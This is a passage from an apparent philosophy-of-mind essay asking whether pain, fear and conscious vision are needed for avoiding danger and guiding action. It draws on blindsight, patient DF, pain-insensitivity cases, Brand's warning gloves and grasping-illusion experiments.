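One reply is that the imagined brain lacks valence, because nothing is good or bad for it. Whether this is right depends on which of two views of valence is correct, a distinction Mikhalevich takes from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. On the first view, valence is a felt quality, so unfelt numbers can't have it. On the second, valence is a representation of how good or bad something is, so the numbers may be all there is to it, and the feeling is optional. Carruthers prefers the second view because he finds it simpler, but Mikhalevich points out that the simpler view needn't be true. Even the first view doesn't answer the objection,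 since the brain could still do its job using numbers without felt valence.

Newen and Montemayor concede that an unconscious mechanism could raise the alarm, but they ask why a person who felt no pain wouldn't touch the stove again. They mention that people who can't feel pain tend to die young. However, these people may lack the warning signal as well as the feeling, so we can't learn from their cases what an unfelt signal could do. Newen and Montemayor's better argument is that pain teaches more general lessons than unconscious learning does. Someone who has never touched a nettle before can learn from one sting to avoid nettles. But this may be because burns, cuts and stings all produce the same kind of signal, and unfelt numbers could provide a shared signal too.

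Cabanac argues that pleasure is useful because it saves an animal from having to understand its own physiology. That explains why an animal should have a simple signal that sums up its needs, but the signal wouldn't have to be felt.

In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Damasio allowed that the brain can represent a feeling without the person being conscious of it. Part of his answer is that when people know they have a feeling, it can affect them beyond the present moment, and they can take it into account when they plan. This is plausible, but it attributes the benefit to knowing about the feeling. Block would call this a function of access, and the imagined brain could also make its numbers available for planning.

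Moncoucy and colleagues agree that unconscious systems could in principle signal danger and opportunity, but they argue that feelings have become goals in their own right. People parachute off cliffs for the thrill, even though it may kill them. People who seek a pleasure they have had before are trying to have the experience again, and most of them have never heard of the opioid receptors involved. Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that experience can't be a mere by-product.

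They are right that we can't describe what these people are trying to do without mentioning experience, but this doesn't show that the experience causes the behaviour. An epiphenomenalist can say that a brain state produced both the thrill and the memory that sends the jumper back to the cliff. Harmful behaviour also doesn't require a feeling as its goal. A moth circles a lamp because the light misleads a system that used to work well, and the imagined brain could go wrong in a similar way if something raised its numbers without doing it any good.

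Moncoucy and colleagues think that internal signals become feelings only when the right systems take them up, but they say that such systems may be necessary without being sufficient. So they can't give the bolder answer that a brain whose numbers did everything that pain and pleasure do would feel pain and pleasure, and that it would be a mistake to call those numbers unfelt.

Humphrey can accept the imagined brain, since he thinks many animals have something like it. But he has to show that mattering to oneself changes what an animal does. He suggests looking for animals that seek out sensations for their own sake, keep a sense of who they are over time and understand what others feel. These are reasonable signs to look for, but a brain could apparently give great weight to its own survival, and keep a detailed record of itself and others, without experiencing anything.

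Humphrey's main evidence that experience makes the difference is that people with blindsight typically don't regard their ability to see as their own. But he also describes a patient, TN, who lost the primary visual cortex on both sides. TN says he has no visual sensations, yet he comments on what he perceives without being asked. Humphrey suggests that other patients don't do this because their remaining normal sight interferes. If that is the reason, their missing sensations don't explain why they don't regard their blindsight as their own.

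## Can danger be detected and avoided without being felt?

The spinal cord does a small part of what an imaginary brain that runs on unfelt numbers would do. When a cook touches a hot pan, nerve cells detect the heat, the hand pulls away, and the cook feels pain. Physiologists call detecting damage or the threat of it "nociception", and keep the word "pain" for the feeling.

The hand pulls away as follows:

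1. Heat makes nociceptors fire. These are nerve cells with endings in the skin.
2. Their signals travel up the arm to the spinal cord.
3. Neurons there pass the signals to motor neurons, which contract the muscles that bend the arm. Other neurons relax the muscles that straighten it.
4. The hand comes off the pan. Meanwhile, signals are on their way up to the brain, and the pain starts shortly afterwards.

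Recoiling from a hot stove may not require the capacity to feel pain, although National Geographic's *Scientists are unraveling the mysteries of pain* says it does. The recoil begins without the brain and, as Huxley noted, people with spinal injuries may draw back a foot that they can't feel. The article also credits pain with keeping us from walking barefoot over broken glass. This is more plausible, because we have to remember what glass does and choose another way round, which no spinal reflex can do.

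### Freezing and feeling afraid

LeDoux (2022) argues in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that keeping still while a predator passes may not require fear, although it takes more than a spinal reflex. LeDoux, a neuroscientist, has studied how rats learn about danger. A rat that hears a tone and then gets a shock will later freeze when it hears the tone alone. LeDoux and others traced the signal to one part of the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain, where learning changes the connections between nerve cells. The signal then goes to another part of the amygdala, which sets off the freezing and prepares the body for danger. People came to call the amygdala the brain's "fear centre".

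LeDoux thinks this name is a mistake, and admits that he wasn't always clear enough about it. In his view, information about a threat goes both to the amygdala, which controls defensive reactions, and to the cortex, where cognitive processes put together the experience of being afraid. Someone who freezes at the sight of a snake will usually feel afraid too, but the fear doesn't cause the freezing. He would rather call the amygdala's network a "defensive survival circuit" and keep the word "fear" for the feeling.

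He thinks the distinction also helps explain why anxiety treatments aren't more effective. Much of the research behind them deals with defensive reactions, but patients mostly seek help because of how they feel. *Threat Response System* applies the same idea to pain, and suggests that painkillers may disappoint people with chronic pain because the drugs mostly act on regions below the cortex.

Jaak Panksepp, who proposed the SEEKING emotion, took the opposite view. According to *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, he started from evidence that the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, control defensive behaviour in rats, and concluded that the same system produces the feeling of fear in both rats and people. Patients' reports of intense fear when surgeons stimulated the periaqueductal grey support his conclusion. If he was right, feeling afraid could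 be part of what makes an animal freeze or run.

LeDoux replies that people with damage to the amygdala can still feel emotions in some conditions. This is good evidence against a fear centre in the amygdala, but it is less of a problem for Panksepp, because such patients still have a periaqueductal grey. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* mentions another of LeDoux's arguments, that people's reports of fear often don't match their behaviour or their bodily responses. We would expect this if there were two systems, but it could also happen because people misjudge their feelings and because a heart can speed up for many reasons.

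His best evidence would be people who react to a threat they haven't seen and who feel no fear at all.

### Faces in the blind field

In 2009, Marco Tamietto, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues looked for such reactions in two people with blindsight, DB and GY. The researchers showed them pictures of fearful and happy people in either the sighted or the blind part of their visual field. They used electrodes on the face to record activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning, and also measured the patients' pupils, which widen with arousal.

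The patients' faces reacted to the emotion in pictures they couldn't see. Their faces reacted faster to these than to pictures they could see, and their pupils widened more. Pictures of bodies had much the same effect as pictures of faces, so the patients weren't simply copying an expression.

Researchers disagree about whether people with blindsight really see nothing, as *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) explains. Some think blindsight is very poor conscious vision, and that patients deny seeing anything because the experience is so unlike ordinary sight. One patient was accurate only on trials in which she reported at least some awareness. GY has sometimes reported being aware of things in his blind field, though not in the way he sees things in his sighted field.

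Two findings make it harder to explain patients' reports by cautious answering alone. When experimenters match a patient's accuracy in the two halves of the visual field, the patient still reports awareness only in the sighted half. Patients also do better at choosing between two options than at saying whether anything appeared, even after researchers correct for the difference between the tasks. However, Derrien and colleagues note that a patient's standard for saying yes may shift from trial to trial.

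Even if the patients saw nothing, they may have felt something. A person can feel uneasy without knowing why, and we would expect such unease to widen the pupils. Derrien and colleagues describe a rating scale that lets patients answer "I felt something" as well as "I saw something". About half the patients in one group could sense when something appeared in the blind field, although they couldn't detect it in a forced-choice test. Other researchers still dispute this finding, and it did not involve fear. But it suggests that asking patients only what they saw may miss the kind of experience that an alarm would produce.

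LeDoux answers this, at least for healthy people, by citing a study in which people reported no emotion in response to unseen emotional pictures, even when the experimenters pressed them. The result supports his view if the pictures set off a full defensive reaction, but if the reaction was faint, Panksepp could say that the fear was too faint to notice.

### Do unseen threats get priority?

If the brain evaluates threats without awareness, an unseen snake or angry face should have some advantage over an unseen neutral picture. *Are visual threats prioritized without awareness?* (Hedger, Gray and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of experiments that used three methods and tested 2,696 people in total.

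In the masked visual probe task, experimenters flash a threatening picture on one side of the screen and a neutral one on the other, usually for less than 40 milliseconds, and then cover both with masks. A visible target then appears on one side. If people respond faster to targets on the side where the threat was, the threat has drawn their attention.

In binocular rivalry, one eye gets a threatening picture and the other gets a neutral one, and people report which they see first or for longer. The third method, continuous flash suppression, hides a picture, and researchers usually measure how long the picture takes to become visible.

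| Method | People | Advantage for threats (95% interval) | Advantage for fearful faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked visual probe | 1,407 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.40) | 0.58 |
| Binocular rivalry | 788 | 0.47 (0.30 to 0.63) | 0.73 |
| Breaking flash suppression | 501 | −0.14 (−0.45 to 0.17) | 0.49 |

The advantage is the average difference between threatening and neutral pictures, divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. An advantage of 0.28 for masked probes means that a randomly chosen person has about a 58% chance of responding faster after a threat, where 50% would mean no advantage. The chance of favouring the threat is 63% for rivalry and 46% for flash suppression.

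So the first two methods found an effect and the third didn't, but people in the first two may have been aware of the pictures. Of the 44 results from masked probes, 18 came from experiments with no awareness test. The tests in the other experiments were usually so insensitive that someone could choose correctly up to 68% of the time and still count as unaware. The effect was also larger when the mask came 30 milliseconds or more after the picture, a delay at which many people can detect the picture. Hedger and colleagues found no sign that weaker tests went with larger effects, but the tests were too similar to rule out a link.

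In rivalry, people see the threatening picture part of the time, and may keep it in view longer because they have seen it. The threatening picture's advantage was 0.57 when experimenters measured the total time people saw each picture, but 0.27 when they counted only which picture appeared first.

Only fearful faces had a reliable advantage with all three methods, which is odd because an angry face is usually the more direct threat. Hedger and colleagues suspect that the wide eyes of fearful faces are easier to see because they show more white and so have more contrast. Fearful faces broke through flash suppression just as well upside down, when people find the expression much harder to recognise. But turning them upside down did reduce their advantage in rivalry.

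A crude danger detector might respond to the whites of eyes without needing to recognise an expression. But the same results would appear if the visual system favoured high contrast regardless of danger.

In 2015, Hedger, Adams and Garner measured both attention and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. When people saw threatening pictures, they sweated more than they did for other pictures, and their attention went to the threatening ones. Neither happened on trials when the pictures stayed hidden.

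However, even a visible threat isn't always perceived sooner. In the two experiments in *Experimental evidence for visual prior entry of angry faces*, with 44 and 63 people, participants didn't perceive an angry face as appearing any earlier than other faces shown at about the same time. Frightening them with a horror film or the prospect of giving a speech to experts made no difference. So an unseen angry face may fail to draw attention for reasons other than lack of awareness.

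These results make it doubtful that healthy people have a general system for detecting threats they can't see. But they don't show that people detect threats by feeling fear. The hidden pictures, like the masked symbols in the learning experiments, may have given the brain too little information.

### People born without pain

It would help to find people who detect damage normally but don't feel it. People with congenital insensitivity to pain seem the obvious candidates. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described a boy in Pakistan who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died at about 14, after jumping off a roof. Others with the condition bite their tongues, break bones without noticing and wear out their joints.

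The boy's relatives who shared the condition had mutations in a gene for a sodium channel that nociceptors need to pass on their signals. In other forms of the condition, the nerve fibres never develop properly. Either way, the spinal cord gets no signal to make the hand pull away, and the brain gets none to learn from, consciously or unconsciously. Because these people lack the signal as well as the feeling, we can't tell from their injuries what the feeling adds.

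Milder cases have the same problem. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes an Italian family, the Marsilis, who feel pain only briefly and have many broken bones and scars. It also describes Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who often burns or cuts herself doing housework. As a child she broke an arm while roller-skating, and nobody treated it until it had begun to set at an odd angle. But her mutations affect chemicals that the brain uses for many purposes. She is also unusually forgetful, for example, which may contribute to her injuries.

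Pain also protects us from less dramatic dangers than the ones in these stories. Lying still in bed for long enough damages the skin, and most of us prevent this by shifting when we become uncomfortable. It's hard to say how much of this movement depends on feeling the discomfort, since people also turn over in their sleep.

### Pain that people don't mind

People with pain asymbolia are more informative, because they do feel pain. The condition usually follows damage to the insula, a region folded inside the cortex. If a doctor pricks their hand, they can say that it hurts, but they may smile and not pull it away, and some have injured themselves badly.

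Morphine can have a similar effect. The essay quotes Dennett on patients given the drug when already in pain. They commonly report that the pain is as strong as before but that they no longer mind it.

The opposite can also happen. After a stroke, a German patient could no longer feel heat or pain normally on one side of his body. When experimenters applied enough heat to his arm on that side, he became agitated and described something "clearly unpleasant", but he denied that it was burning or even slightly painful.

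So pain has at least two parts, a sensation we recognise as pain and an unpleasantness that makes it bad. The sensation alone doesn't make people with asymbolia protect themselves. This counts against the simple claim that pain protects us because we feel it, and suggests that the unpleasantness matters more.

But the unpleasantness of pain may not have to be felt for people to protect themselves. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients with asymbolia who also failed to react to threatening gestures. Their brain damage may have disrupted whatever makes people treat a threat as important, and the unpleasantness of pain may have gone at the same time. If so, we can't tell whether people normally protect themselves because pain feels bad, or pain feels bad because the brain is already giving the injury a high priority.

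### Brand's gloves

Leprosy can destroy the nerves in the hands and feet of people who grew up feeling pain normally. Paul Brand, a surgeon who worked with leprosy patients in India, showed that most of the damage to their hands and feet came from injuries and infections they hadn't noticed, not from the disease rotting the flesh, as many doctors had thought. The patients had lost the warnings of pain, as the International Leprosy Association puts it, so they kept using hands and feet that needed rest.

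He then tried to make some. Brand and Yancey (1993), in *The gift nobody wants*, tell how his team in the United States built gloves and socks with sensors that measured pressure and heat. A small computer was to warn the wearer when the readings became dangerous. The team tried several kinds of warning:

- **Sound.** Patients heard a signal in one ear, which got louder if they pressed too hard. A man turning a stiff screw would hear the warning and carry on turning.
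- **Light.** Flashing lights were just as easy to ignore.
- **Electric shocks.** The team gave the shocks to a part of the body that still had feeling, such as the armpit. These did hurt. But when patients wanted to do something that would set off the shock, they switched the system off, did it, and switched it on again.

Brand eventually gave up, partly because of the patients, but the system would have been a poor replacement for nerves even if they had been perfectly obedient. The sensors were expensive and soon wore out, and it was hard to program a computer to tell a firm but safe grip from a harmful one. Pressure that is harmless once can also break down the skin if repeated over thousands of steps.

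The patients' behavior was understandable, because finishing the job was useful now and the ulcer would come later, if at all. An opinion piece published by IASP, the International Association for the Study of Pain, proposes devices that inflict "smart pain" to warn us of modern dangers, including a car that gives the driver shocks. Brand's experience suggests that many drivers would soon switch the shocks off.

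Brand's work doesn't show that an alarm has to be felt, because he never compared a felt alarm with an unfelt one. His patients heard the sounds, saw the lights and felt the shocks, so they were conscious of every warning. The sounds and lights failed because they didn't make it unpleasant to go on. The shocks did make it unpleasant, but they failed because the patients could turn them off.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* offers a theory of why pain has to be out of our control. A creature that felt pleasure whenever it followed its plan would enjoy running across burning sand to reach water. If the water weren't there, nothing would make it stop before it ruined its feet. Humans keep feeling the pain whatever they believe about the water. We can put up with it for a good enough reason, but we can't decide that it no longer matters. The psychologist Shimon Edelman and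 his colleagues have a related idea, summarised in Genetic Literacy Project's *Is there an evolutionary advantage to feeling pain?* (2021). They suggest that pain is a burden that makes an animal's choice of action more reliable.

Both theories explain why a warning should be burdensome and hard to switch off. Neither requires the burden to be felt, unless being unable to ignore a warning is all it means for the warning to feel bad. The essay comes close to this view, since it equates the painfulness of pain with the way pain forces us to take it into account in our plans. If that is right, any alarm that worked as pain does would feel bad, and it would make no sense to ask whether an unfelt alarm could work as well.

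Suppose instead that danger can be detected and avoided without being felt. An engineer could then build a glove that forced the hand open when the pressure got too high, without the patient feeling anything. It would protect the hand better than Brand's buzzer did, but it would also make the patient drop a heavy pan even if it would land on a child's foot. To replace pain properly, the device would have to influence the patient's decisions without taking them over, perhaps by sending a signal directly to the parts of the brain that make decisions. If patients with such an implant put down the screwdriver in time and honestly said that they had felt nothing, not even a reluctance to go on, we would have good evidence that the alarm doesn't have to be felt. If they said that turning the screw had started to seem like a bad idea, we would again have to ask whether that was a feeling.

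## Must a person consciously see an object to act on it?

A hand can pull away from a hot pan when the brain knows nothing about the pan except that it burns. Picking the pan up takes more. The hand has to go to the handle, turn to match its angle and open wide enough to fit round it. People can usually see what they pick up, so it's natural to assume that seeing it makes all this possible. But this assumption combines several claims:

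- Conscious sight steers the movement, by supplying the position, angle and width that the hand needs.
- People need conscious sight to pick out an object and start acting on it.
- People need conscious sight to act on an object from memory, or to use what they know about it.

Any of these could be true even if the others are false.

### Two routes through the visual brain

Most visual information enters the cortex through the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, and then follows two main routes. The ventral stream runs forward to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs up to the back of the parietal lobe. In 1992, Goodale and Milner proposed that the ventral stream produces our conscious perception of objects, while the dorsal stream controls our movements towards them.

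Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, supports this with evidence about the streams' connections. The dorsal stream connects directly with structures that control the eyes and limbs. The ventral stream has few or no such connections and leads instead to regions involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

The two jobs also need different information. To recognise a mug, we have to ignore its position, since it is the same mug near or far, but to grasp it we need to know exactly where it is. *The resonant brain* argues that the brain's categories for objects can't direct a hand, because they stay the same wherever the object is. The representations that can direct a hand can't be used to recognise objects, so the streams have to work together.

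### Posting a card

In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning nearly killed a 34-year-old woman known in the literature as DF. Afterwards she couldn't recognise common objects, or even her husband, by sight. She could still see colours and textures, but she couldn't tell a square block from an oblong one. Neurologists call this condition visual form agnosia.

Milner and his colleagues showed DF a disc with a large slot in it and turned the disc to different angles. Her descriptions of the slot's angle bore little or no relation to the real one. But when they asked her to post a card through the slot, she did it easily, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as she started to reach. She also failed when she had to hold a card at the same angle as the slot without reaching for it, so her difficulty wasn't just in putting what she saw into words.

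The researchers then used blocks that had the same surface area but different widths. When people reach for an object, their finger and thumb open widest about three quarters of the way there, and they open wider for wider objects. DF's finger and thumb did the same. But when she had to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching for it, her answers were unrelated to its actual width.

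Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) reviewed two decades of such tests in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*. DF's grip matched the width of the blocks somewhat less closely than other people's, but her estimates of width were never better than chance. In 2012, another group compared her earlier results with those of 20 healthy people and found that she was slightly worse at posting cards. So her actions aren't quite normal, but they are far better than her judgements.

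People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the dorsal stream, have the opposite problem. According to *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* (2024), they can fluently describe what they see but have great difficulty acting on it. One patient, RV, could easily tell apart irregular flat shapes that DF couldn't. But unlike DF, who placed her fingers well, RV put hers in the wrong places when she picked the shapes up, and the shapes often slipped out of her grasp.

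DF's case suggests that people can steer a hand without being aware of an object's shape or angle, and RV's case suggests that being aware of the shape isn't enough to steer the hand. But DF could see that there was a coloured thing in front of her, and someone had asked her to pick it up, so we can't learn from her case whether a person could choose an object and begin to reach for it without seeing it at all.

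The contrast between the two conditions is also imperfect. Optic ataxia mainly affects reaching for objects in peripheral vision, and DF is bad at that too. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports that her cortex is abnormally thin in part of the dorsal stream on both sides of the brain, as well as in the ventral stream.

### Does DF rely on touch?

In 2012, the psychologist Thomas Schenk offered a different explanation of DF's success. He used a mirror to make an object appear where there was nothing to touch. When DF reached for it, her grip no longer matched its width. Schenk concluded that her vision of shape is too poor to guide her hand by itself. In ordinary tests she feels the object at the end of each reach, and he thought she used that feedback to correct her next attempts.

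Milner and Goodale's group replied that someone who closes their fingers on empty space is only pretending to grasp. To pretend convincingly, you have to perceive the object's shape, which DF can't do. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* points out that Schenk's objects stood 7 cm tall, so DF's hand probably touched nothing, not even the table.

To test this, Whitwell and his colleagues put a real object behind the mirror that was always the same width, whatever width DF saw in the mirror, so touching it couldn't help her get the width right. Her grip still followed the width of the object in the mirror. They also let her pick up each block right after estimating its width, but her estimates didn't improve.

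This is a good answer to the claim that DF needs accurate information from touch. She does apparently need to touch something, and adding that requirement to the theory would be suspiciously convenient if she were the only evidence for it. But healthy people also grasp differently when there is nothing behind the mirror, with their grip changing with the object's width much as it does when they estimate the width by hand.

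Another of Schenk's findings is harder to fit into the theory. *Sharing the World* (2025) reports that DF could say which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but not which was nearer to a cross. The same was true when she had to make movements instead of judgements. Perhaps she has kept information about where things are relative to her hand, but lost information about where they are relative to one another. Since she could answer the question about her finger, some of the information that guides hands must be available for report, so we can't assume that everything the dorsal stream uses is unconscious.

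DF also used her movements to work out what she couldn't see. When researchers asked her to copy a sloping line, she traced it in the air and then repeated the movement on paper. When they stopped her from tracing it, she imagined doing so. She couldn't copy the line if she had to start drawing as soon as it appeared.

### Grasping under an illusion

DF's brain damage is widespread, so researchers have looked for a similar split in healthy people. They have often used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks smaller when large circles surround it and larger when small circles do.

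In 1995, Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale placed two thin solid discs side by side, one among large circles and one among small ones. They first measured how much the discs had to differ in size for each person to see them as equal. They then asked people to pick up the disc on one side if the two looked the same size, and the disc on the other side if they looked different, so that each reach also showed what the person had seen. People's choices followed the illusion created by the circles, but how wide they opened their fingers depended mostly on the disc's real size.

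*How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions in grasping* notes that in Aglioti's own data, the illusion affected people's grip about 65% as much as it affected their judgements, though many writers have cited the study as evidence that the illusion doesn't affect grasping. The comparison may also have been unfair, because people judged two discs against each other but grasped only one, and comparing two discs directly makes the illusion about 50% stronger. If the illusion affected grasping just as much as it affects judgements of a single disc, we would expect the effect on grip to be about 67% of the effect on judgements in this comparison.

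Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested this with 144 people in four laboratories, after reviewers had approved their methods. They showed only one disc and its surrounding circles at a time. They also corrected for some measures exaggerating differences in size. In one earlier study, for example, when a disc was 1 mm wider, people estimating its width held their finger and thumb about 1.6 mm further apart, so this measure would exaggerate any illusion too. After the correction, the illusion affected grasping about as much as it affected judgements.

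Goodale and others suggested that people treat the surrounding circles as obstacles. People would reach into the gap between the disc and the circles if their fingers fit, and otherwise open their hand wider to go round the circles. Circles close to the disc should then always produce a wider grip. Kopiske and colleagues instead found that people's grip was wider for small circles far from the disc than for large circles close to it, which fits the illusion but not the obstacle theory.

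Whitwell and Goodale objected that only a display with two discs is a proper test. In their reply, *Do visual illusions affect grasping?*, Kopiske and colleagues pointed out that Goodale's own group had earlier used single displays to argue that grasping resists the illusion. They added that both sides now accept that a single display affects grasping and judgement to a similar degree.

In *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023) then returned to using two discs, with 24 participants. On average, the discs had to differ by 2.6 mm to look the same. When participants estimated the size of their chosen disc with finger and thumb, they followed the illusion, but when they grasped it, they followed its real size. Critics had suggested that people resist the illusion when grasping because they look only at their target, but these participants looked at the target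 for longer when estimating than when grasping. The comparison was also fairer than Aglioti's because participants estimated one disc at a time. But the experiment was small, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why grasping should resist the illusion only when there are two displays.

Other illusions show a clearer difference between grasping and judgement. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) used one that changed people's judgements of size by about 10% but had no effect on their grasp. They suggest that we grasp an object by moving our fingers to positions on it, rather than by opening them to match its size. The Ebbinghaus illusion may affect grasping because, unlike most size illusions, it also changes where the object's edges seem to be.

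*A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* describes people picking up large objects with both hands. Because of an illusion, the shorter object looked longer. People held their fingers 215 mm apart to show the size of the shorter object and 205 mm apart for the longer one. But when they reached to grasp the objects, they opened their hands to 253 mm for the shorter one and 260 mm for the longer one.

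Illusions influence some everyday movements. *Deceptive illusory cues can influence orthogonally directed manual length estimations* (2025) cites studies in which illusions made people lift their feet higher when climbing stairs.

If someone misjudges an object's size but opens their hand correctly, the size they experience can't be setting their grip. If the illusion affects both the judgement and the grip, the experienced size still may not set the grip, because an unconscious estimate of size may be responsible for both. So Kopiske's results weaken one argument for two separate visual systems, but they don't show that conscious sight steers the hand.

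### When the target moves

Experiments on reaching for a moving target avoid some of these problems. Our eyes move in quick jumps, and we see very little during each jump. If an experimenter shifts the target during a jump, people often don't notice, but their hand goes to the new position. Earl reports that people begin to correct a reach within 100 to 120 milliseconds but take about 150 to 300 milliseconds to become aware that the target or their hand has moved.

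The time it takes to become aware of something is difficult to measure, and an experience that arises late could still affect the end of a long reach. But when people never notice the shift, they can't be using awareness of it to correct their reach. This is good evidence against the claim about steering, at least for small corrections.

Earl also describes two researchers who tested themselves by swinging a hammer at a light that flashed somewhere along a line. Sometimes they didn't notice the flash because their eyes were moving, but they were just as fast and accurate as when they did. Earl concludes that they both started and steered the swing unconsciously. However, they had already decided to hit any light that appeared, so the flash may have triggered a response they had consciously prepared, as with the unseen stop signals in van Gaal's experiments. They may also have glimpsed the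 light and immediately forgotten it.

### Guessing, grasping and walking

DF can see that something is there, but people with blindsight typically say they see nothing in the blind part of their visual field. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked one of them, DB, to guess, and he could point towards spots of light and usually say whether a line was horizontal or vertical. Another patient, GY, could judge which way something was moving. Some patients can also shape their hand to fit an object. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale mention a young woman with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side, who opened her hand wider for wider objects in her blind field.

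Visual information may reach the dorsal stream through the midbrain, bypassing the primary visual cortex. Derrien and colleagues report that when GY moved in response to things in his blind field, brain scans showed activity in dorsal visual regions but not in ventral ones.

TN, the man without visual sensations whom Humphrey described, normally walked with a cane. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues asked him to walk down a corridor without it. They had put boxes and other obstacles in his way but didn't tell him. He walked round all of them, and afterwards he didn't seem to know that he had avoided anything. Echoes may have helped him, but the researchers thought he was using what remained of his vision.

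But some researchers think blindsight is only very poor conscious vision. If they are right, patients with blindsight may consciously see the objects they act on. Phillips defended this view in 2021 using signal detection theory, which separates how much information people have from how much they require before they say they saw something.

Suppose a patient's brain registers evidence that a light has appeared. This evidence averages 0 when there is no light and 1 when there is a faint one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the patient says "I saw it" only when the evidence exceeds 2.5, they will report about 7% of the faint lights. But if they have to say which of two moments contained the light, and they choose the one with more evidence, they will be right about 76% of the time. They would seem to be detecting lights they couldn't see, when they had only been cautious about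 saying they saw them.

Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied in the same year that a high standard for saying yes may reflect what the person perceives, and not just caution. For example, if arrowheads make one line look longer than another, a person will be more inclined to call it longer. This counts as a bias under the theory, even though the lines do look different. Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but they think blindsight is important because patients are much less aware than their performance would suggest.

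They are right that Phillips can't treat every such bias as a reluctance to report. But patients with less awareness than expected may still have some, and only patients with none would show that people can act on something without any awareness of it. Kim and Chong add that blindsight, too, seems to disappear in some studies that use graded ratings.

DF did no better than chance even when she had to say whether two blocks were the same or different, so caution can't explain why she seemed unaware of their shape. Her case is better evidence than the blindsight patients' that people can use a visual detail to guide a movement without consciously seeing that detail.

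### Acting later, and knowing what a thing is for

DF can match her grip to an object in front of her, but she loses this ability almost as soon as the object is taken away. When researchers remove a block and ask people to show how they would have picked it up, healthy people can still match its width after 30 seconds, but DF can't after two. The young woman with blindsight could also match her grip to unseen objects only if she reached for them at once.

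DF doesn't have a general problem with memory. When she pretends to pick up an orange, she opens her hand wider than for a strawberry, because she remembers both fruits from before her accident. Milner infers that the dorsal stream guides action only while an object is in view, and that people have to use a representation from the ventral stream once it has gone. This fits an experiment on healthy people, in which magnetic pulses over a shape-processing area of the ventral stream disrupted delayed but not immediate grasping.

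Kanai and colleagues use DF's failure to support their view that consciousness keeps information available over time. But the damage to her ventral stream may have removed both her experience of shape and her ability to store it, so we can't tell whether storing shape depends on experiencing it. After testing DF again, Constanze Hesse and Thomas Schenk argued in 2014 that delayed actions don't always need the ventral stream.

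DF has trouble acting on some objects even when they are in front of her. When she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and her errors were nearly always about 90 degrees. She seemed to be using the angle of one edge without combining it with the angle of the other. When she picks up everyday tools, she opens and turns her hand correctly but may not grip them in the right way to use them.

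To grasp a hammer for use, a person has to know which end is the handle and what the hammer is for. *ERP-based evidence for the independent processing of structural and functional action semantics* (2025) describes a theory that we use one system to grasp an object for use and another to grasp or move it based on its shape. We also need to recognise objects to judge how tightly to hold them, since we can't see weight and have to remember how heavy similar things were.

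Being aware of a tool doesn't ensure that we use what we know about it. Sarah Creem and Dennis Proffitt found that healthy people doing a demanding verbal task sometimes picked up tools in the wrong way for using them. They still reached accurately, and presumably they could see the tools. So they probably lacked access to what they knew about the tools, and DF may lack the same access.

### Choosing the target

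In 2001, the philosopher Andy Clark proposed that conscious visual experience is for selecting targets and types of action, while other processes work out the details of the movement. You see a mug among other things on a table and decide to take it by the handle, but you don't have to experience exactly how wide your fingers open. Clark drew on a comparison by Goodale and others to a person operating a distant robot. The operator looks at a picture of the scene and marks the rock they want, and the robot uses its own sensors to reach it.

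This fits most of the evidence. DF knew there was a block in front of her, and the people who corrected their reach without noticing had already chosen their target. TN had decided to walk down the corridor. His walk shows that people can respond to unseen objects without being asked, but he was only avoiding the obstacles on his way somewhere else. It would be a greater problem for Clark if TN had been tired and had gone to sit on an unseen chair.

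Robert Kentridge and his colleagues reported in 1999 that signals GY didn't see could direct his attention within his blind field. If so, the brain can select a place without awareness of what is there, which may be another difficulty for Clark's hypothesis. Clark could reply that his hypothesis concerns choices based on reasoning and memory, which require more than having one's attention drawn somewhere. This distinction is reasonable, but it narrows his claim. It also brings back Block's objection, since such choices may depend on access rather than experience.

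The recent evidence mostly supports a limited version of Clark's view. In a 2025 study by Höhmann and colleagues, participants couldn't choose correctly between symbols they didn't see, even after long practice with visible ones. *Sharing the World* suggests that conscious experience usually presents objects in relation to one another, while movements depend more on where objects are relative to the body. Experience would then be well suited to picking out the mug behind the kettle. DF might find that difficult even if both were within easy reach.

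But the brain's representation of an unseen object may be too weak to act on. Kim and Chong gave a similar explanation in 2026 for failures to learn from masked symbols. DF's grasping shows that a representation can be good enough to guide the hand without reaching awareness, but it hasn't been shown that such a representation can be good enough for choosing.

The remaining claim is that people normally use information they consciously see to choose objects and to act on what they know about them. To test whether they need the experience itself, researchers would have to give a thirsty person equally good information about two mugs, make sure the person consciously experienced only one of them, and see which one they reached for.

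## Do animals use consciousness in these ways?

Monkeys and bees can't tell researchers whether they saw a mug or felt pain from a hot surface, so researchers usually find out what awareness helps people do, then look for the same abilities in animals.

### Looking for a cluster

Finding one such ability in an animal isn't enough to show that it is conscious, as Birch (2020) explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. For example, learning to avoid something isn't enough to show that an animal has felt pain, even though people often learn to avoid things that have hurt them. Researchers have found learned avoidance in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, and in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is 1 mm long and has 302 neurons.

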